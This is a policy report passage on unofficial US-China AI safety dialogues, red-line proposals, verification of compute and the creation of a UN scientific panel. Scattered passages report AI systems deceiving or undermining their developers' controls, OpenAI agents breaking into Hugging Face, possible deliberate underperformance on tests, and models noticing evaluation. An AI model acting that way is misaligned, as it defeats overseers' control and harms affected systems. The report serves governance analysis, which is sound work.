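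The best-known series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists began at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the 2023 Bletchley summit. Its conveners were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs. Fynn Heide, who co-founded the forum, also co-wrote the first IAPS guide, so the series is a good test of whether the guide's advice is practical.

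| Meeting | Organisers | Participants | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | The four conveners | 20 signatories from China, North America and Europe, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum | 25 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu | Red lines for AI development |
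| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank | 33 signatories, including former Irish president Mary Robinson and Sam Bowman of Anthropic | AI safety as a global public good; emergency agreements, safety guarantees and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Hinton, Yao, Russell, Fu Ying and Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai laboratory, among others | Evidence that AI systems deceive their makers; required safety checks and red lines that outsiders can verify |

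The statements became more specific over two years. In 2023 the scientists asked for coordination in general terms, and in Venice they described institutions that could provide it. In Shanghai they cited as evidence experiments in which existing models had undermined their developers' controls, and officials could ask their own experts to check those results.

Participants also got to know each other. Of the 20 people who signed at Oxford, 11 signed again in both Beijing and Venice, including Bengio and two of the organisers. Repeated contact builds trust, but because many of the signatories were the same, the later statements are not new evidence of what scientists in general believe. They are also not independent of the two scientific panels that Bengio helps to lead.

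In Beijing the scientists spent the first day on discussion and the statement. On the second day they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, but did not name the officials or say what they would do next. The Shanghai group also met senior Chinese officials. In Venice the scientists presented their statement to a group of policymakers, who may have included Americans. However, the organisers have not publicised any session with serving US officials like the sessions with Chinese officials. None of the four meetings took place in the United States.

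Company representation is similarly uneven. The Beijing signatories included senior people from Zhipu, ByteDance and RealAI, while Bowman is the only listed signatory from a large American AI developer at any of the meetings. So the meetings have offered Chinese officials a direct account of what Western scientists fear, but the participants have had less contact with the American companies and officials whose decisions they hope to change.

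### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run a quieter dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Two of its American participants, former officials Ryan Hass and David Edelman, described it in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). They recorded the podcast at a United Nations conference where Edelman had just appeared on stage with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

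The group's main worry is that AI could lead the two countries into a war that neither intended. Xiao had warned in May that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Edelman also said both sides recognise the danger that terrorists or criminals could use AI to hack computers or develop biological weapons. He said the talks rest on mutual interest, since the governments don't trust each other.

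Edelman said that serving officials don't have time for 100 hours of dialogue or a 50-page study of each question, so they rely on outsiders to explore where policies might overlap. Because the participants in these talks are outside government, officials can adopt an idea or deny any connection with it. He also thought it significant that people in Beijing admitted the technology is moving faster than their government can.

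Neither man named a proposal that officials took from the dialogue. Such a claim would be hard to check because the talks are deniable, and a government that borrows an idea from them has no reason to say so. The podcast is good evidence of the subjects they discussed and of what the participants believe they contribute, but it is weaker evidence of influence because both men belong to the institution that runs the talks.

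Hass also said that progress is "very jagged", with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden gains. That is plausible in diplomacy, but it makes failure hard to recognise, since anyone can say that an unproductive dialogue hasn't reached its breakthrough yet. A funder could ask participants to agree in advance on a result they expect within two years, such as a shared list of terms or a scenario exercise that officials attend.

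### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called the talks "shambolic". He said the two sides had not done the diplomatic preparation and arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. Outside experts could have helped by finding out beforehand what each side wanted to discuss, but Hass did not say whether anyone asked them.

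In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. If so, a badly prepared meeting led to a result within six months. But the United States had already committed to human control of nuclear launches in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it had little to concede. Neither the newsletter nor the podcast names any expert who contributed to the wording.

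The official talks then lapsed as a new American administration with less interest in AI safety took office. Meanwhile, Hinton and Yao were discussing deceptive AI in Shanghai. Unofficial talks could continue during the lapse, but they did not quickly restart the official ones.

### Claude Mythos and the revival in 2026

Chinese experts asked for official talks before any crisis made them urgent. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to the newsletter, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. The International Dialogues had therefore kept in contact with at least one person who could make the case at a prominent diplomatic forum.

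That spring the public learned about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. A model like Mythos would be expected to raise this concern.

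On the first day of Trump's visit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, published an essay on US-China relations. It cited the International AI Safety Report on how fast AI was advancing and gave Mythos, a new American model, as an example. The essay did not represent official policy, but it shows that Chinese policy analysts were using an expert panel's findings.

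Mythos probably made AI more urgent, but trade gave the two presidents a reason to meet. Bessent listed the planned AI talks as one of three main achievements of the visit, along with those on trade and investment. Trump's confidence may also have helped. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought Trump felt freer to approve talks because he believed the United States was ahead.

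Xiao published her own advice on 12 May. She called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed narrow cooperation on evaluating safety, joint or parallel scenario exercises, common terminology, and ways to communicate about AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested extending the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia. He also wanted more detailed rules for assessing risk, because he considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

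### The September agreement

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they began about four months after it, by which time OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The presidents had therefore revived only a plan for talks in May. The talks were part of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a news report from Taiwan, names Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the joint chairs.

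At the end of that week, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November. The White House called the November dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue.

The incident channel closely matches one of Xiao's proposals from May. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the presidents also agreed on a memorandum about military crisis communications, and officials could have borrowed the idea from there. The Hugging Face breach was another obvious reason to want an incident channel. To credit the Brookings-Tsinghua group, an analyst would need a memo, a briefing or an official's testimony that connects Xiao's idea with the text.

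Soon after the summit, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, described China's hopes for the November session. This commentary account belongs to China's state broadcaster. It had spoken to a core participant in the Track II talks and to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. The second of them named three aims:

- The two sides should define major risks and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
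- They should settle which incidents a country must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what follows if it doesn't.
- They should take AI governance into a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries have a voice.

The first two aims also resemble what Xiao had asked for. The account drew on sources in both circles but attributed the list only to the negotiating side. Participants in the unofficial talks may have influenced the negotiators, or the negotiators may have told the participants about plans already in place.

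Track II participants could still work on the details, many of which were undecided. In October, experts discussed practical steps at a Brookings event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that a hotline's value depends on whether the text defines what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

### What the leaders said and wrote at Shenzhen

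In a speech on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said Washington wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and to keep human judgement "firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

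Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second wording is narrower and could allow a drone to choose and attack a single target without a person's approval. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

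VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese account also differed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This aim is broader, but it is one leader's appeal and does not mention military decisions.

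Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Sun had hoped in May to bring Russia into the understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. The declaration shows that the three governments could agree on a related principle, but the quoted sentence doesn't refer to AI.

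None of these accounts mentions experts playing a part at Shenzhen. The leaders had a 2024 text to build on, and both wanted to show progress while they argued about chips. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supported the idea of human control, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Xiao's proposed scenario exercises would address that shortage. UDN reported that the governments had set the next session of their dialogue for 27 November.

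### How unofficial talks fail

Participants may lack access to the officials who matter. Organisers can check this before the meeting by asking which official has agreed to receive the results, and by what date. If nobody has, the organisers are relying on publicity to reach officials. Participants may also have good contacts in the wrong ministry. The Treasury leads the American side of the official AI dialogue, so a participant whose contacts are in the Pentagon or the State Department may be briefing people who aren't writing the agenda.

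Chinese participants usually have closer ties to their government than Americans do. Guest and colleagues expected these ties to limit what Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret it. They cited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded, quasi-government laboratory whose chairman and director both signed the Beijing statement. Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Cold War Pugwash meetings. Such ties also make officials more likely to hear about the discussion, so the dialogue would lose much of its purpose if these people were excluded. One warning sign is a participant whose views change only when official policy does.

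Two sides can also sign the same statement and mean different things by it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chatham House found that governments define AI safety differently. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University welcomed exchanges on incidents and testing but said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into American rules on risk. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. An American official might well call some of those restrictions safety measures. Such misunderstandings tend to appear when someone tries to turn a statement into a procedure, or when the English and Chinese texts don't match.

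Leaks are harder to detect because the side that gains has good reason to keep quiet. A laboratory may notice a rival using an unpublished method but will seldom know whether the rival got it from a participant, got it from a spy or discovered it independently. A more visible sign of leaks is that companies stop letting their researchers attend.

Governments and institutions can also use talks for appearances. A minister can point to a dialogue as proof of concern about AI while doing nothing else, and a company can send a scientist to look responsible. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said of the Shenzhen summit that both sides might start with something easy to have results to show. Starting this way may build trust, but having results to show may also become the whole purpose. The talks are probably for show if each meeting produces only a photograph and a date for the next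 one, with no text, named contacts or change in anyone's rules.

### Whether talks help a rival

The case against these talks is that the country in the lead has more to lose. Its scientists may give away methods, reveal weak points or help a rival judge how boldly it can act. Guest and Williams also noted a complaint among American policymakers that the United States must make concessions just to get China to talk. Trump argued more simply after the September summit: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also claimed that China wanted to stop American progress.

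Talks could also make a race more dangerous, though the theory is inconclusive. Guest and Williams compared two mathematical models of competition between AI developers. In the older model, developers take greater risks when they know more about each other's progress. In the newer one, they do so only when a small lead greatly increases a developer's chance of building the technology first. Both models assume that developers make perfectly consistent decisions, so neither is a good basis for policy.

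Defenders of the talks reply that information flows both ways. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argue that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. By the same reasoning, Beijing gains insight into America's. The exchange helps the United States only if it learns more than it reveals, or if both countries benefit from avoiding the same accident or attack. Choosing topics carefully limits what each side reveals, and much of what remains on the IAPS list concerns rules and testing practice rather than how to build a more powerful model.

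A channel for reporting incidents makes the trade-off unavoidable. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid, a useful warning would have to include what the agents could do and how they escaped. Track II participants should keep that kind of information to themselves, but governments may decide to share it. Guest and Williams did not count deliberate sharing as a leak, and they noted that rivals have sometimes made their relations more stable by choosing to reveal military capabilities.

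## Turning scientific agreement into proposals governments can adopt

Even when scientists from rival countries agree that an AI system might escape human control, governments may still not know what to do about it. A proposal has to contain something that a government can sign, fund or check. On 24 November 2026, Guterres asked the UN Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Few governments would object to that list, but to act on it, a diplomat would still need to know what the baselines are, who runs the evaluations and who pays.

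Experts have tried to answer such questions in four main forms, which differ mostly in how far governments must trust each other.

| Form | What a government does | Trust it needs in rivals | How to tell that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research agenda | Pays for work on agreed topics | Little, since each country can do the work alone and choose what to publish | Money moves to those topics, and other countries use the results |
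| Red line | Bans an AI behaviour or use | A lot, unless outsiders can see a violation | A developer changes or withdraws a system that failed an agreed test |
| Verification | Lets others check its claims | A lot at first, because inspectors may learn secrets or miss cheating | Rivals accept the result of a check, even an unwelcome one |
| New institution | Gives a body a mandate, members and money | Little for a body that writes reports, a great deal for one that can stop a project | Governments use its work when they make decisions |

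### A shared research agenda

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which AI safety research matters most. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and people from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes. An eight-member committee had drafted a text, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on priority lists that companies, institutes and academics had published. Participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the organisers revised it over several rounds.

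*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It leaves out policy research. It supports cooperation by arguing that some safety knowledge gives nobody much of a competitive edge, and compares this knowledge to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

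Song and colleagues describe comments and revisions but no vote or ranking, so a funding agency can't tell which topics had the most support. The list is also so broad that most agencies could find their existing programme in it.

The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the new edition in July, with four main changes:

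- Societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures and misuse, became a fourth research area, because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention was not enough.
- Several priorities were new or more prominent. They include safeguards for models that anyone can download and alter, tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and checks on the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI.
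- A companion report set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.
- A separate note sorted the priorities by policy area, from cyberattacks to child safety.

The note brings the agenda closer to something a ministry could use. For example, a health or security ministry can learn from it that experts want better screening of commercial DNA orders and studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker make a biological weapon. But the note includes no budget, deadline or responsible agency.

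Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and a think tank under China's industry ministry are among the 2026 contributors, but were not on the 2025 list. Neither list names anyone from a US federal agency, so the agenda has more backing from Chinese industry than before but no visible support from the American government. The agenda is also connected to the unofficial talks, since all four conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) sat on the 2026 steering committee.

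In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues conceded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They described the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature, and said the remaining obstacle was getting companies to adopt it. Funding more research would do little about a problem like that, because developers would need stronger incentives, which a research agenda cannot supply.

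### Research that rivals can share

Even a research agenda can make a rival stronger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four dangers of joint work: it might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then examines four fields for these dangers.

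| Field | Why rivals might share it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They mostly confirm what a country already claims about its systems | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents | They write down what all sides already know | Countries or companies bend a standard to their own advantage |
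| Infrastructure, such as shared computing power | It spreads costs and makes results comparable | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with them |
| Evaluations | Countries could build on each other's test results | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities also help a rival to improve its own |

They judged verification methods and protocols to be the easier fields for cooperation, without ruling out the other two. In the early 1960s, the United States set a precedent for sharing a safety device with an enemy by giving the Soviet Union basic designs for a lock that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

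Some work within each field is more sensitive than the rest. Testing whether models give biased answers reveals little of military value, but testing whether they can break into computers may reveal a great deal. This may be why the Singapore scientists listed some risk evaluations as promising for cooperation, even though Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations in the harder group.

Bucknall and colleagues base their paper on reasoned judgement, not on a test of what happens when rivals cooperate. They compare the risks and leave the benefits for later work. A topic can be safe to share because it matters little, so a government would also need an analysis of the benefits before choosing where to spend money.

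A country with little trust in its rivals could start with what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, in which each side pursues the same goal separately. Collaboration, such as running a joint computing cluster, can follow later but doesn't have to.

### The Beijing red lines

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
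2. take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
3. substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
4. be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
5. be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

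IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would require developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would stay within the red lines. It also calls on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. An auditor could check that figure if there were an agreed definition of safety research.

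The lines themselves are harder to check because they depend on words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". The Hugging Face breach sounds like a violation of the fourth line, but whether OpenAI's agents crossed it depends on how much damage counts as serious and whether the line covers an attack that people stopped in time. Two governments could read the same incident report and disagree in good faith.

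To turn a red line into a rule, someone has to choose a test, a pass mark, who runs the test, and what happens if a model doesn't pass. For self-copying, a tester could put a model in a sealed environment and see whether it can copy itself to another computer. If the model never succeeds in 300 independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate under those conditions is below about 1%. Governments would still have to decide whether 1% is low enough. The calculation also assumes that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, which testers can no longer take for granted.

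Experts regard the work of defining technical red lines for AI as unfinished. The 2025 Singapore Consensus listed them as a subject for future research, and the 2026 edition still called for lines clear enough to apply in practice. Scientists may therefore take some time to give diplomats finished definitions.

### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025 two non-profit groups, CeSIA and The Future Society (2025), took the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* to the UN General Assembly. The call urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By July 2026 the groups listed more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

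The organisers gave examples of possible lines but endorsed none of them, leaving the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch or using it for mass surveillance, and others concern what systems can do, such as replicating without permission. As with the AI company employees' letter of July 2026, leaving the details open made the appeal easier to sign, but a government could support it without accepting any limit on its own companies.

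Under the proposed route, the UN's scientific panel would publish a brief on measurable red lines, states would endorse a first set at the India summit in February 2026, and the UN dialogue in July would refine them. By December, either the General Assembly would welcome the red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would open treaty talks. The panel's first brief was instead about the Hugging Face breach. Asking the panel for a brief on red lines was also awkward because it is not allowed to make recommendations and its co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, had signed the Call before joining.

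CeSIA and The Future Society reported being in contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and holding six workshops in five countries. Participants at every workshop raised the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The organisers took this as a sign of convergence, though the same campaign had convened all six workshops.

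News coverage up to late November 2026 reports no agreement of the kind the Call demanded, only requests for one. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that in September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged common safety limits and independent verification. At Bridgetown in November, Xinhua reported, participants asked for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres set a one-year deadline for a framework, but in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* he describes the summit's call as one to "begin discussions". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit either the deadline or the looser call for discussions, depending on which governments prefer.

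### Why red lines stall

Autonomous weapons are one of the Call's examples, and diplomats have worked on them for far longer than on frontier AI. In an interview for Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traced the UN's discussions to a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. On 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed in Geneva to work towards an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 of them had wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any state can block a text under the forum's consensus rule. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that it is still undecided whether the 2028 measures will be legally enforceable.

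The chair called the two-year mandate a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch saw it as delay. Clearer wording alone would not have settled the matter, because some states with the weapons did not want to be bound. But vague wording does make it easier to refuse, since a government can say that it supports the aim and is still studying the definition. Goldberg also noted that governments in rich and poor countries disagree about what makes AI dangerous, so some may see a limit that others consider urgent as a distraction.

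Campaigners reply that a coalition can act without the great powers. They cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which smaller states and civil society groups achieved although the largest military powers stayed out. The comparison is limited because countries that joined the mine ban gave up their own mines, whereas most countries have no frontier AI developer to restrain. Their leverage comes from deciding which companies may sell to them. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris declaration before getting access to markets. A coalition of large markets could make that condition costly for companies to ignore, if its members were willing to go without the best models.

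### What experts propose to verify

Agreements between rivals last longer when each side can see whether the other is complying. Bucknall and colleagues define verification as confirming an existing claim, such as a developer's statement that a model was trained on a particular dataset. This reveals less than finding out what data the model was trained on, which is a form of assessment.

They describe several things that outsiders might confirm:

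- how much computing power a developer used, and where its data centres are;
- whether a model learned from the stated data;
- whether an auditor reported the results of an audit accurately;
- whether a system meets a precise specification, by mathematical proof;
- whether AI produced a given image, text or recording.

Computing power is the most natural starting point because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Suppose a treaty required countries to declare any training run above 10^25 operations, the figure in the EU's law. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so it would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the threshold. Inspectors who knew the number of chips and how long they had run could therefore check a declaration without seeing the model.

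But they would have to be sure there were no other chips. A developer could also split the work between sites or tamper with the meters. Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup, and say the methods for building checks into hardware are still at an early stage. In July 2026 the Singapore scientists still listed such hardware as a research priority.

Inspections can reveal secrets, such as the security systems in a data centre. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, limited what the flights could reveal by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. AI inspectors could similarly agree in advance on what their instruments may record. Each side may also fear that the other has built a hidden flaw into a jointly developed device. Developing the device in public and paying people to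 find flaws would reduce that risk.

The largest gap is between what outsiders can measure and what people fear. A computing record doesn't show whether a model can deceive its makers, and it would not have helped anyone predict what OpenAI's agents did during their test. The Beijing scientists mentioned mathematical proofs, but according to Bucknall and colleagues, current methods of formal proof are inadequate for language models and for complex agents that deal with people. Behavioural tests are also becoming less reliable. In the Singapore report, Bengio and colleagues cite a finding by the testing organisation Apollo Research that one of Anthropic's Claude models remarked on being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its real behaviour.

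Scientists can work on these problems before there is an agreement to verify. Eastern and Western experts met in 1958 to study how to detect nuclear tests, years before their governments signed a treaty limiting such tests. Joint development also matters because a government is more likely to trust an unwelcome reading from an instrument its own engineers helped build.

### One proposal from start to finish

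The UN's scientific panel is the clearest example of governments adopting an expert proposal on AI. Several groups proposed similar panels in 2023 and 2024, but they disagreed about how much such a panel should do.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a July 2023 paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, described four possible bodies. The mildest was a commission that would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The other three would respectively set and monitor standards, spread access to the technology, and run a large joint programme of safety research. That October, the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt and several policy scholars proposed an International Panel on AI Safety modelled on the IPCC. Scientists rather than diplomats would lead it, and it would focus on the capabilities and dangers of advanced systems.

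By August 2024, the interim International AI Safety Report had been published, and those designing a UN body had to decide how it would fit beside the report. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) favoured two efforts in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*: a broad one under the UN, for legitimacy, and a separate independent report on the risks of advanced AI, for speed and depth.

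Guterres had meanwhile appointed a High-Level Advisory Body of 39 experts. Its interim report, in December 2023, described functions the world needed, such as regular scientific assessment, before settling on institutions to perform them. The final report, in September 2024, recommended an independent panel that would issue "an annual report surveying AI-related capabilities, opportunities, risks, and uncertainties", as Bucknall and colleagues quote it. The experts also asked for quarterly digests on how AI could serve development goals, a policy dialogue twice a year, a global fund and a small AI office inside the UN.

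Three days after that report came out, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which included a commitment to create a panel. The final report can't have prompted that commitment, since drafts of the compact had already included a panel for months. The Advisory Body more plausibly influenced the compact through its interim report and its members' contacts with negotiators. The compact left the details of the panel open, and Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that ended in resolution 79/325 in August 2025.

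| Design feature | Who proposed it | What happened in the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in charge, not diplomats | Suleyman and Schmidt; Advisory Body | Survived: members serve in a personal capacity |
| Annual report | Advisory Body | Survived |
| Opportunities as well as risks | Ho and colleagues; Advisory Body | Survived |
| Focus on the dangers of advanced AI | Suleyman and Schmidt | Dropped in favour of all non-military AI |
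| Quarterly digests on development | Advisory Body | Replaced by briefs when the panel sees a need |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Advisory Body | Cut to once a year |
| A new UN office to support the panel | Advisory Body | Dropped: existing staff and voluntary donations |
| A council to approve members, and no direct ties to industry or government | Morse and colleagues | Dropped: the General Assembly appoints, and company staff may serve |

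Governments kept the features that cost little and imposed no obligations. Most of the features they dropped would have required funding or limited their choice of panel members. The panel's wide scope probably helped too, because countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it had a reason to vote for the panel.

The outcome looks a lot like what Pouget and colleagues recommended, with a broad UN panel alongside the narrower Safety Report. Governments may have ended up with both simply by creating one without ending the other.

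The panel's first report came 33 months after Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal, even though the panel cannot inspect laboratories or recommend policies.

### A proposal for a UN-centred framework

A much larger plan comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) proposed a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly that would coordinate UN agencies, set standards and have some power to oversee compliance. The report, dated November 2025, appeared as a preprint a year later. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Contributors came from several countries, but the writing group was entirely from Chinese institutions.

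An appendix lists 25 mechanisms, each with a precedent in another field. They include shared safety tests, a common scale for classifying risks, funds for poorer countries and regular reviews of whether states keep their promises. In an emergency, countries would follow joint procedures for suspending risky experiments, halting a model's deployment or freezing financial flows.

A government could sign parts of this proposal and fund others, but its weak point is verification. The appendix doesn't specify which experiments are risky enough to suspend, who would decide, or how anyone would know that a laboratory had complied. The red lines and the verification research haven't answered these questions yet either. The emergency powers would also require more trust than any other proposal in this field, because a state would have to let outsiders halt work at its leading companies based on evidence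 that a rival might have supplied.

Zeng and colleagues cite the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes as an example of binding arbitration, but its appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A powerful member could disable an AI tribunal in the same way.

The politics are also difficult. Zeng and colleagues criticise export controls and "technological blockades", and want developing countries to get computing power and other technology under agreed controls. Many of the 117 governments that voted for the UN panel's members might welcome that, but it is unlikely to appeal to the United States, which restricts chip sales to China and called even an advisory panel an overreach.

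Individual pieces could still be useful. Zeng and colleagues suggest cross-border reporting on the most dangerous models, modeled partly on the 1986 convention that requires states to give early warning of nuclear accidents. The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026 without a global platform, and other countries could adopt the same reporting duty once someone defines what counts as an incident.

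## Bringing the advice to summits, the UN and safety institutes

On 20 February 2026, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia joined AI scientists and campaigners at a summit in New Delhi to discuss how countries could coordinate on AI safety. The discussion almost certainly came too late to change the summit's declaration, which was dated 19 February. Diplomats had been circulating drafts since at least 10 February.

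Finished advice reaches officials by four main routes.

| Route | Who controls access | What the expert can expect to change |
|---|---|---|
| A slot on a summit programme | The host government or the organiser of a side event | Who knows about the problem and whom to call; rarely the summit's text |
| A formal presentation to states | The body whose resolution created the slot | The facts that delegations start from |
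| A briefing by a national adviser | The adviser's own government | Wording and negotiating instructions, while the draft is still open |
| Technical staff in a safety institute | The institute, and the companies that grant access to models | How governments test models and read the results |

AI Safety Connect, which holds sessions at every AI summit and at the UN General Assembly, ran the one in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records what the speakers said. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, asked for a common system for reporting AI incidents. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, wanted the leading laboratories to slow down. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, promised a new edition of the Singapore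 Consensus. The new edition appeared in July, but her government was already preparing it when she spoke. Organisers also can't make the most important guests attend. AI Safety Connect's events had attracted Americans but "not necessarily always government presence", one of its staff told Axios (2025).

A formal presentation gets governments to attend. The UN panel's co-chairs presented their report in Geneva at a plenary open to every member state, including the two that had voted against the panel. But they had to present on the date the UN set, and the panel's mandate barred them from making recommendations.

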